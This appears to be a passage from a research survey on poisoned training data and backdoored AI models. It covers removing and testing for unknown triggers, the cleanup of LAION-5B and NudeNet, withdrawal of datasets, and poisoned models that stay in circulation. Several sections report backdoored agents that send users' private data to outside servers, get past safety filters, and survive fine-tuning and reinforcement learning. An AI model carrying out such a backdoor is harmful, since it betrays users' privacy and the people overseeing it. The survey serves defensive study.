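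Huang and colleagues used more varied triggers, including places, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. But in all their poisoned examples, the model wrote a set phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then carried out the harmful action. This shared pattern may have made it easier for one removal to affect several backdoors. When the original and the added backdoor had the same type of trigger, and so the same set phrase, planting the added one always at least weakened the original. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't choose a matching type on purpose, but could plant several backdoors of different types.

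A real attacker could also prepare for these defences. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changes unlike those that common removals make. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, leaving their scanner fewer approximate triggers to find.

### Testing for a trigger nobody knows

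To measure a backdoor's attack success rate, a developer needs inputs that contain the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, a model that has lost the backdoor and one that still has it can give the same answers to every test the developer runs. Good benchmark scores don't show that the backdoor is gone, because backdoored models usually score well too.

A scan with no alarm provides some reassurance about the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a fixed-sentence backdoor at 10%. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, or about 12%. If it never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance to

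0.10 × 0.12 / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

For a backdoor that the scanner can't detect at all, the chance stays at 10%.

Test backdoors can show whether the removal method works on a particular model. One team plants a backdoor in a copy of the model and keeps the trigger secret. A second team then applies the method it would use against the attacker's backdoor, which is to plant a different backdoor and remove it. The first team checks whether the secret backdoor still works. They repeat the test with as many kinds of trigger and behaviour as they can think of, using a fresh copy each time because several backdoors in one model can affect one another.

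The number of tests limits what the developer can conclude. If the method removes all of 20 test backdoors, its failure rate on backdoors of that sort could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, or 14%,

at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. At the training settings above, 300 tests on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 chip-hours, which a large developer could afford.

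The developer also has to decide what counts as removed. Huang and colleagues treated a backdoor as cleared once its success rate fell below 5%. In an agent with access to a bank account, a trigger that works one time in 25 is still dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying it.

Even 300 successes would be evidence only about backdoors like the ones tested. The developer would have planted those in a finished model, while the attacker's poison may have been spread through pretraining. Developers could reduce this difference by including harmless test poison in every pretraining run, as Gaperon's developers did, before they know of any attack. If a later removal attempt fails on those test backdoors, the developer has a strong reason to doubt that it removed the attacker's.

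## How was LAION-5B withdrawn, cleaned and released again?

LAION, the German nonprofit that publishes LAION-5B, withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 suspected links. The images came in with an ordinary crawl of the web, and there is no sign that anyone planted them to change a model, so they were harmful content rather than poison. LAION therefore had no trigger to look for, but it had to remove the links without looking at the images or showing anyone else where they were.

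### From a user's complaint to a search

In 2021, LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that LAION had tried to remove child sexual abuse material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media reported. Before release, LAION used a machine-learning model to compare each image with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that some of the terms were badly chosen, such as "underage", a legal concept that such a model doesn't really learn. He believed that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-protection organisation from the start.

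In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found another entry with an alarming caption and alerted Thiel, who began a systematic search in September 2023.

Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse material. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or re-saves a picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely. At the service's default limit of five requests a second, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so Thiel checked only samples that seemed most likely to contain illegal images.

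Most US institutions may not view suspected child sexual abuse images, even to verify them, and Thiel's team never opened one. PhotoDNA fetched each file. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's reporting hotline and is allowed to view the images, checked the matches. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel tried were dead, so he couldn't tell what they had led to.

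### Withdrawn in a day, repaired in eight months

In its notice of 19 December, LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the illegal data to be deleted immediately. LAION also took down LAION-400M and every derivative dataset it knew of and could reach.

It asked everyone else to delete LAION-5B or remove the suspected links. Only deletion was practical, because people with copies could not tell which links were suspect. The Stanford report similarly advised anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete that set or have an intermediary clean it, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

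LAION at first hoped to finish its review in the second half of January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. But it did not receive the first hashes of illegal images until 20 February, and the last arrived on 24 April, according to the log published with the new version (LAION, 2024).

### Matching hashes without opening an image

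Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of the abuse images they have identified. LAION could compare these lists with its dataset because it already had a hash of each image. It had computed these hashes in March 2023 to defend against the poisoning through expired websites that Carlini and colleagues had described.

A year later, the same hashes let LAION search for illegal images by comparing two lists of short codes, so nobody at LAION had to open a link. Without the hashes, LAION would have had to download billions of images again, including the illegal ones, and would have missed those that had since gone offline.

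Three organisations supplied lists:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The first two lists make up the 16.2 million hashes that LAION cites. The matches add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the 2,236 links that LAION removed. LAION doesn't explain the difference, but it probably counted a link once for every list on which it appeared. If so, between 607 and 625 links were on both the Canadian and the Stanford lists, since the British list had only 18 matches.

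Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched more links than the other 16.2 million, presumably because Thiel compiled them by searching this dataset. The two hotlines' lists could have matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, or 51%. LAION now advises anyone building a dataset from the web to get such lists from the hotlines. That is good advice, but a developer who compared only exact hashes might miss about half of what a dedicated search would find.

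### How many links were there?

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to potential abuse images known to its partners, and says this bound refutes claims of many thousands. It thinks far fewer links still worked, because hotlines usually get known images taken offline. Stanford had validated 1,008 links as live, so LAION thinks the other 1,228 were probably dead. But copies that people made before the links died may still contain the images.

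The Stanford study, by contrast, described its own count as significantly too low. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher because of the dead links, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what he had found.

LAION's figure is an upper bound only for exact copies of images on the lists, not for resized or recompressed ones. At least 1,400 of the 3,114 Stanford hashes matched nothing in LAION's records. If Thiel computed those hashes from images he found through LAION-5B, some of the files had probably changed since LAION recorded them.

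Capture-recapture, the method for estimating a total from the overlap between two searches, also suggests a higher number. Taking 616 as the overlap between the Canadian and Stanford matches gives

total ≈ 1,129 × 1,714 / 616 ≈ 3,100.

By this estimate, LAION's matching found just over 70% of the suspected links. The true total could well be higher, because the searches were not independent. Thiel relied on the Canadian Centre to confirm his matches, and both searches were best at finding images that somebody had already reported. Still, the estimate is closer to LAION's figure than to the largest multiples Thiel had in mind.

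Looser matching finds more altered copies but also flags more harmless images. Amazon scanned its AI training data for known abuse images in 2025 and removed the matches before training, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon sent 380,000 reports of matches in six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Amazon later said that it had chosen an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

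That threshold makes sense for keeping illegal images out of a model, since wrongly deleting a picture does very little harm, but it leads to poor reports to the authorities. Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could do little with them.

### Hiding the illegal links among harmless ones

After matching the hashes, LAION knew which links to remove, but it couldn't safely publish a new version with only those links missing. Many people still had the old version, and comparing the two would have given them a list of 2,236 links to suspected abuse images. Thiel had run into the same problem. The sites that host such datasets record every change, so even an ordinary correction would have listed the deleted addresses. He came to think that the datasets needed a much larger change, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children.

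LAION's solution was along these lines. Besides the 2,236 links, it removed millions of others that were probably harmless or at least legal. It chose them with a score, already part of the original dataset, that estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe. It released two versions:

| Version | What LAION removed besides the matched links | Total removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Links with a score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
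| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Links with a score above 0.45, to exclude most explicit images | 176 million (3.0%) |

The matched links make up about one in 29,000 of the links missing from the first version and one in 79,000 of those missing from the second. Child-protection organisations recommended the words used in the text filter.

Someone with an old copy can now clean it by deleting everything that isn't on the new list. This removes the illegal images along with many others, without revealing which were illegal. It also avoids downloading billions of images again. LAION added no links to the new version, so this method brings in no unchecked content.

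This method also removes millions of harmless images, which hardly matters in a dataset of more than five billion. The comparison works only if the old copy still has its web addresses or the original hashes. A derivative dataset that lacks both and contains resized images can't be cleaned this way.

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used the method on a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators. Many of the candidate images came from the old English-language part of LAION-5B. Of these, they kept only the ones that also appeared in the corresponding research-safe version, which removed 1.29 million images.

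They then ran three classifiers for explicit images over the whole collection and deleted every image that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. Some of these came from sources other than LAION, and some were false alarms. Even so, the number suggests that the research-safe version alone is not enough for a developer who wants no explicit images. Finally, they looked at the 100 images most similar to a few known explicit ones and found nothing more to remove, though this is a light test for a collection of this size.

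Other developers have started from the cleaned version instead. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents *Re-LAION-Caption 19M*, a dataset with more detailed image descriptions.

### Who should have heard first?

LAION objected that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg, not from Stanford, and only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. Researchers who find a computer security flaw usually tell the organisation responsible first and give it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same, because the delay left the links in circulation for longer.

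Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. He said the study was not "some kind of gotcha" and that people at many stages had made serious mistakes. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, its researchers had reported the addresses of the images to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, and work to remove the images from the websites was under way when the report came out.

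Those notices were more urgent for the victims, because the images were on public websites whether or not LAION listed them, and only the websites could take them down. Thiel also had some reason to doubt that a private warning would achieve much. The August 2022 complaint had gone seven months without an answer, and he said the person who first came to him had been unable to get anyone to act.

However, LAION has the better argument about timing, because Stanford could have warned it as well as reporting the images to the hotlines. LAION-5B could still be downloaded throughout the autumn of 2023, and LAION's withdrawal within a day suggests that an earlier warning would have stopped this sooner. Thiel was unsure whether he could lawfully send LAION links to the images, but a warning would not have needed links, or even the hashes he sent in 2024.

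Stanford could reasonably have given LAION a short deadline, perhaps a week or two, before publishing. LAION could have withdrawn the dataset in that time, though cleaning it took eight months. A longer delay would have been harder to justify, because people who already had copies also needed to know about the images.

### What the new version left undone

Re-LAION-5B is clean only of images that the hotlines had already identified. LAION gives July 2024 as the cut-off, although the last hash list in its log dates from April. The hotlines keep identifying old images, so some links that passed in 2024 may match a later list. LAION can repeat the comparison with the hashes it has, again without opening any images. But if it then published a new version with only a few dozen links missing, anyone comparing the two versions could again find the links to illegal images, so every later correction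 also has to remove a large number of harmless links.

Hash lists of abuse images don't help find other private or harmful material. During the review, the campaign group Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to ordinary photographs of children, some with details that could identify the child. LAION found sensitive information in only some of these but removed all 399. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed the removal and said the photographs it found showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

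It had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, fewer than 5,900 links, so there are very probably many more such photographs. Nobody keeps a list of hashes for ordinary family pictures, so someone has to find each one and ask for its removal, and the request may fail. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), one of LAION-5B's developers told a person who had found their own medical records through the dataset that the website hosting the images was responsible.

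The new version also didn't change copies that people had already downloaded or models trained on the old data. LAION urged people with old copies to switch to Re-LAION-5B or clean what they had, but couldn't make them do so or check whether they had. Thiel praised LAION's work when the new version came out but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway had removed one of them, an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before.

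### NudeNet

NudeNet, a smaller dataset, had a similar problem for longer. It contains more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software for detecting nudity, including tools for moderating websites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection searched it and found nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected to be sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The Centre published these findings in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*.

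That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for the matches in LAION-5B. The higher rate is not surprising in a collection of explicit pictures, many of them from social media and pornographic websites. The true rate may be higher still, because the Centre searched only for abuse images it already had on record.

Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contained the images themselves, so they would stay in the dataset even if the websites they came from closed. It had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The Centre sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the images the Centre had identified are no longer available there.

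By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. The Centre looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier.

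## Why do withdrawn datasets stay in use, and what would stop that?

Withdrawn datasets stay in use because a publisher can delete only its own copy. Other people upload the data again or build it into derivative datasets under new names, and researchers keep using these to compare their results with earlier work. A clear notice, a permanent identifier and a public register would help people who want to stop using the data. For a poisoned text corpus, users also need a machine-readable list of the poisoned documents, and the publisher needs a way to contact the makers of derivative datasets.

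### Six datasets and their notices

Deprecation is the formal withdrawal of a dataset, with a notice that explains why and tells users what to do. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or altered after criticism.

| Dataset | Criticism | What the creators did and said |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive labels on pictures of people | Removed over 600,000 images in 2019 and explained why |
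| Tiny Images | Slurs and offensive pictures | Withdrew it in 2020, explained why, and asked users to stop using it and delete their copies |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Photographs of private people, taken from the web without consent | Deleted it in 2019 with no explanation on its website |
| Duke MTMC | Videos of people on a campus, recorded in breach of research-ethics rules | Deleted it in 2019 with no explanation on its website; a lead author apologised in the student newspaper |
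| MegaFace | Possible breach of an Illinois privacy law | Wrote that the project had met its goals and that upkeep was a burden |
| HRT Transgender | Use of YouTube videos without their makers' consent | Left a dead web page; the lead researcher told a reporter that he had stopped giving access three years earlier |

Only the creators of Tiny Images told people to delete their copies. Someone who finds a dead page can't tell whether the creators withdrew the data or just stopped maintaining the website, and someone who already has a copy may never visit the page again. But asking people to delete their copies wasn't enough either, because Luccioni and colleagues found that Tiny Images was still circulating and that researchers were still using it.

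The creators also left related datasets alone. CIFAR-10 is based on Tiny Images and is still in general use, and researchers have used it in many of the experiments on removing poison from image classifiers.

### MS-Celeb-1M after April 2019

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, for research on face recognition. It removed the dataset in April 2019, a few days after the second of two critical reports, and told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents, which also hosted NudeNet.

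In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured how much researchers still used a withdrawn dataset. They sampled about 20% of the papers that cited the dataset or a known derivative and found 54 uses in papers published in 2020, which suggests about 270 uses that year. Some of that work may predate the withdrawal, because papers take months to appear. But the count also leaves out derivatives the researchers could not find and use by companies that publish nothing.

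With the same sampling method, Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of Duke MTMC in 2020, although they could no longer find the original dataset anywhere. Most papers were using derivatives of it. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by the same researchers, reports that at least 116 of the 135 papers that used the Duke data after the withdrawal used a derivative. Deleting every copy of the original would therefore have affected at most 19 of them.

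Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited sharing the data or anything derived from it. When Microsoft took down the dataset's website, it also removed the official copy of the licence, so people who found the data later could no longer easily learn that they weren't supposed to have it.

MS-Celeb-1M was still available more than five years after its withdrawal. Google Dataset Search lists a "cleaned and refined version" on the data-sharing site Kaggle, updated in December 2024 under the name MS1MV2 112x112. The cleaning did not address the lack of consent. Peng and colleagues found five derivatives whose makers had cleaned MS-Celeb-1M, and all five did so to make it more accurate.

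### Why people keep using the old data

Many users don't know which version of a dataset they have. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that people have used for decades to test algorithms. Several versions with different measurements circulated for years before anyone noticed. If a publisher withdraws one version of a dataset and the copies have no version numbers, users can't tell whether theirs is the withdrawn one.

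Papers often don't identify their datasets clearly. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier, and only 6 of 60 papers gave a web address or other means of access. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues couldn't tell which dataset a paper had used.

There is also no complete register of withdrawn datasets. Papers with Code, a website that tracked AI research, came close. Its page for Tiny Images had a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". The site shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Its data is still public, but is of little use as a register if nobody adds new withdrawals.

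Even researchers who know that a dataset has been withdrawn may have a reason to keep using it. They have to show that a new method beats older ones, whose published scores come from the old dataset. This keeps CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 in use, though their problem is much more ordinary than poisoning. Some of the test images, up to 10% in the worse of the two datasets, have duplicates among the training images, so a model can raise its score by memorising the duplicates. Researchers have published corrected versions, but many people still use the originals.

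Conferences can reduce this demand by changing what reviewers ask for. CVPR, a major computer vision conference, added a section on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) in November 2021. *About Datasets*, a set of answers for conference authors, advises against using such data and asks those who feel they must use it to justify doing so in detail. It also forbids reviewers to demand a comparison on a withdrawn dataset, which is probably the most useful of these rules because it removes the main honest reason for using one. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and keeps a list of known cases.

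Peng and colleagues stopped counting before CVPR's change, so their counts can't show whether rules of this kind work. The rules also affect only people who submit papers, and a company doesn't need a reviewer's approval to train a commercial model on a withdrawn corpus.

### Deleted software on mirror servers

Malicious software packages survive deletion in much the same way. Programmers often download Python packages from a mirror, a server that regularly copies the official registry. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 known malicious packages. The mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing still had 1,661 of them, or 82%. (The study's introduction gives 89%, but its detailed count supports 82%.) Tencent's mirror had 67% of the packages, and Alibaba's had only five.

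The high percentages probably overstate how much malware survives. Guo and colleagues searched four of these mirrors for the code of packages the registry had already deleted, so packages that had disappeared everywhere were less likely to be in the sample. The contrast between mirrors is better evidence, since Alibaba's was also one of the four. It suggests that survival depends largely on how each mirror is run. Some mirroring software copies new packages but may not copy deletions.

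Downloads of the leftover packages continued after discovery. For 622 of the 861 packages with download records, the time between discovery and the last download was longer than the time it had taken to discover the package. Nearly a third had more than 100 downloads after discovery. Some of these downloads will have come from other mirrors making copies or researchers collecting samples, rather than from victims.

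A mirror checks the registry regularly, so its operator could fix the problem by copying deletions too, but someone who downloaded a corpus in 2023 has no such connection to its publisher. Guo and colleagues recommend that registries publish a complete list of malicious packages so that mirror operators know exactly what to delete. A similar list of poisoned documents would work for a corpus.

### A framework for withdrawing a dataset

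Luccioni and colleagues propose that dataset creators publish a deprecation report with six parts. They illustrate it with FaceFeels, an invented collection of six million face photographs that a laboratory withdraws over privacy concerns and doubts about the science. The last column of the table below adapts each part to a poisoned text corpus, a case they don't discuss.

| Part of the report | FaceFeels | Poisoned text corpus |
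|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Lack of consent, doubtful science, possible harm | What the poison does, which versions contain it, and how much may still be missing |
| Plan for carrying it out | Email everyone who downloaded the data and ask another host to remove it | Stop downloads, publish a list of bad documents and alert makers of derivatives |
| Appeal | Users have 30 days to object; the laboratory answers within 15 | Users and website owners can dispute individual documents |
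| Timeline | Remove the data 30 days after the announcement | Suspend downloads immediately and settle disputes later |
| Access afterwards | The laboratory keeps a copy for approved audits | An archive keeps a copy for approved research |
| Publication check | Researchers stop using the data in papers unless they have approval | Developers also check the corpus before every training run |

The biggest change is to the timeline, because thirty days' notice helps researchers in the middle of a project but would allow another month of downloads of a corpus known to be poisoned. Luccioni and colleagues accept that some harms call for faster action, and LAION showed that a publisher can take down even a very large dataset within a day.

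The framework also calls for a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that academic journals give each article. The identifier never changes, but the publisher can update the information attached to it, including the web address and status. After a withdrawal, it can lead to the deprecation report instead of the data. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study that found only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI.

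Each version of a corpus needs its own identifier, because the publisher may have removed the poison from some versions and not others. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) reports that the data archive Figshare issues a new identifier when files change, whereas Dryad keeps the old one. Under Dryad's system, readers can't tell from the identifier alone whether a paper used the poisoned files or the corrected ones.

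The framework's third element is a central public repository of deprecation reports, run by a large conference or professional body. Anyone could look up a dataset there or report a problem with one, even if they didn't create it. The closure of Papers with Code is a good reason to choose a host with stable funding.

### A list that software can read

Users need a file that lists each bad document's hash, web address and collection date, along with the versions of the corpus that contain it, because they are unlikely to clean billions of documents by reading a report. A short program could then delete the matches from any copy. Makers of derivative datasets should keep the web addresses, because the hashes will no longer match documents that have been translated or paraphrased.

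Research on retracted science shows why someone also has to run such a program. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, contains 12,229 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, about a third of the retracted papers the study searched for. In a sample of 145, the corpus didn't mention the retraction anywhere for 79% of the papers, so a model trained on it would learn the discredited results without the correction.

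Retractions are easy to find. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, OpenAlex, a free index of research, marked 392 as retracted. A corpus maker who checked every paper against the index before each release could therefore remove nearly all the retracted ones. A register of poisoned documents would have just as little effect as retractions do now if nobody checked corpora against it.

If the poisoned documents contain a backdoor, anyone with an old copy of the corpus can use the published hashes to find them, read the trigger, and try it on models trained on that data. LAION faced a similar problem with links to illegal images, and solved it by also removing millions of harmless links.

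That would work less well here. Suppose a developer deletes 250,000 harmless documents along with 250 poisoned ones, to hide which were poisoned. This would remove less than 0.01% of a corpus of 3.2 billion documents. But a strange phrase that occurs 250 times in the deleted documents and almost nowhere else would still be easy to find. The harmless documents might delay discovery of the trigger, but the developer should assume that someone will eventually find it.

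### Who has the data now?

In the FaceFeels example, the laboratory can email its users because it recorded their addresses. BigCode can also email the users of The Stack. But these emails don't reach people who got the data through a derivative. To reach them, someone has to know which datasets and models were derived from which.

Few people record which datasets a dataset or model was built from. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found recorded links to parent or derivative datasets for only 68 of 2,406 datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named their training datasets in the field meant for this, while 29.6% named the model they were built from.

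An automatic alert that relied on the first field would miss at least 93% of the models. Checking the second field as well could reach some of those, but only if the original model named its data. In a smaller group of 3,338 datasets, about a third lacked even a README, the introductory file where users would expect to find a warning.

Researchers are trying to reconstruct missing records of which datasets were built from which. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a system that searches papers, blogs and dataset pages for mentions of source data and assembles a family tree of datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) does this starting from 83 datasets, and also records how each one was made, for instance by copying a parent dataset or by using it to generate new questions. Knowing how a dataset was made would help in a case of poisoning, because hash matching can find copied documents but not generated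 questions. Both systems cover data for post-training rather than pretraining, and neither can find a source that nobody mentioned.

Recording the links while building a dataset is more reliable. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that stores the origin of each record, so a developer can trace a bad one to its source. But the tool can't add this information to datasets that already exist, and it covers only the step from raw data to finished dataset, so it wouldn't follow poison into a derivative of a derivative.

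Some people have proposed a bill of materials for AI, a standard list of the data and software that went into a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) objects that these proposals, like existing dataset descriptions, cover each item separately without linking it to the others. It suggests that organisations exchange signed statements about what their products depend on. A company that keeps its data secret could then state that its model was not trained on the poisoned version of a corpus, without revealing the rest of the training data. The signature would prove who made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

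### Delete everything or keep a restricted copy?

Deleting the data would prevent misuse of the publisher's copy but would destroy evidence. Luccioni and colleagues want publishers to keep withdrawn datasets under restricted access, because they may be needed in court or to study how they affected products already in use. In the FaceFeels example, auditors can apply for access, but nobody may use the data to train face recognition.

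Under guidelines for scientific data, an archive should remove a dataset that breaks the law or puts people at risk, and leave a "tombstone", a page stating that the data once existed. If the data is merely wrong, Curty recommends keeping it with a clear warning, as journals do with retracted articles.

Curty examined 13 retracted datasets and found that 12 were marked as retracted in their titles, but only one archive blocked new downloads. For one dataset, someone had also added the word "RETRACTED" to every file name. This easy precaution would also suit a corpus, because the warning stays with the files when people copy them.

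Poisoned text falls between the two kinds because it is dangerous to train on but harmless to store. Open downloads with a warning would be too lax, but complete deletion would destroy a corpus that investigators may need years later, when someone discovers a new trigger or invents a better search method. For example, when Guo and colleagues studied malicious Python packages, they could collect the code of some deleted packages only because poorly maintained mirrors still had copies.

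The same reasoning doesn't apply to illegal images, and a publisher should keep only their hashes. Archives can keep malware for research if they store it where nobody will run it by accident.

Keeping a restricted copy of a poisoned corpus adds little risk, since many other people will already have the full corpus. Who controls access matters more. A company that keeps the only official copy could refuse researchers who want to examine its mistakes, so an independent archive, such as a university library, would be a better place to keep it.

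## What happens to models already released, and who must be told?

A company that runs a poisoned model on its own servers can block, change or replace it for all users at once. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can take down the official copy and warn them, but can't make them stop using theirs. The poison may also have affected other models that were fine-tuned from the poisoned model, merged with it or trained on its answers. Laws in the EU, California and New York require some developers to report serious incidents, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened, so a developer who finds poison before it has done any known harm will usually have no duty to report it. Users then depend on the developer choosing to tell them.

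### Hosted and downloadable models

| Response | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | Stops all use, but breaks customers' products | Stops downloads from the official page; existing copies keep working |
| Filter inputs and outputs | The company checks every prompt and answer | Each user has to install the filter and can remove it |
| Patch it by unlearning | Everyone gets the changed model | Only people who download the new version get it |
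| Replace it with an older or retrained model | Everyone gets the replacement | Each user has to switch |

A hosting company may also have logs of past prompts. If the company knows the trigger, it can search the logs to see whether anyone has used the trigger and how the model responded. Nobody has such a record for a model that thousands of people run on their own computers.

Filtering is the fastest of these responses, and it can protect users while the developer prepares a better repair. A filter for an agent has to check everything the agent reads, because the trigger may be in a web page or a tool's output rather than the user's message. In one experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid the trigger in a web page's code, where an agent would read it but a person viewing the page would not.

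General safety filters do little if the company doesn't know the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents with a backdoor that sent users' private information to an outside server. The backdoor worked in 100% of tasks with software tools and 92% of tasks on websites. They then separately tested two filters that inspected what the agent read and did. The backdoor still worked in 100% of tool tasks with either filter, and in 85% of web tasks with one filter and 93% with the other. A call to an outside server can look legitimate if the filter doesn't have the user's request to compare it with.

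Until the company finds the trigger, it would do better to restrict the agent's actions, for example by allowing it to contact only approved addresses. This limits the damage from some backdoors, but a backdoor that deletes files or sends email through an approved account would still work.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 image generator trained on LAION data. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model had no known backdoor, but there was concern that illegal images in the data had helped it produce abuse images. Stanford's report on LAION-5B identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

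LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023, but the model stayed on its official page for another eight months. In August 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why it was still public. Runway deleted it from Hugging Face days later, on 29 August. In a statement quoted by ABC News, Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. Thiel wanted developers to withdraw all such "tainted models".

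Copies were soon back on Hugging Face. One community account last updated its copy on 7 September 2024, nine days after the deletion, and the page later showed 2.36 million downloads. That count includes automated downloads, so it doesn't measure how many people use the model. Two more copies, described in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* and *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, were still online in the summer of 2026.

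The deletion interrupted some people's work, but they couldn't learn from it why they should stop using the model. In July 2025, aki0327 asked in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* for access to the missing page, and another user recommended a copy "with the same content". In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai announced the deletion to users of a model that depended on the original and advised them to use something else, but gave no reason.

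Hosting sites could do more than the developer to stop the spread of a withdrawn model. They can compute a hash of each model file and block exact copies, though not versions that someone has fine-tuned or compressed. They would also have to share their lists of hashes, because users can upload a model banned on one site to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned thousands of models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

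### Fine-tuning and merging

When a company fine-tunes a poisoned model, the backdoor usually remains. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in tool tasks and 100% of the time in web tasks. The agents had learned it from data that was 25% or 50% poison, so a backdoor learned from a few hundred poisoned web pages might be weaker.

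Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding another backdoored agent for completing ordinary tasks. After three rounds, its success rate on those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent never lost a reward for leaking information.

People also merge models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them, to get one model with the abilities of several (*Backdoor Vectors*, 2025). *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) cites two earlier attacks in which a backdoor from one model kept working in the merged one. The attackers had designed those backdoors to survive merging, and a backdoor from poisoned web text might not survive it.

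### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn only from the text the teacher generates, or also from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference matters a great deal for backdoors. The study's two teacher models refused almost every request containing a trigger made of three common words. The researchers trained four student models on the teachers' responses to ordinary prompts, with no examples of the backdoor, and then measured how often the students refused requests with the trigger.

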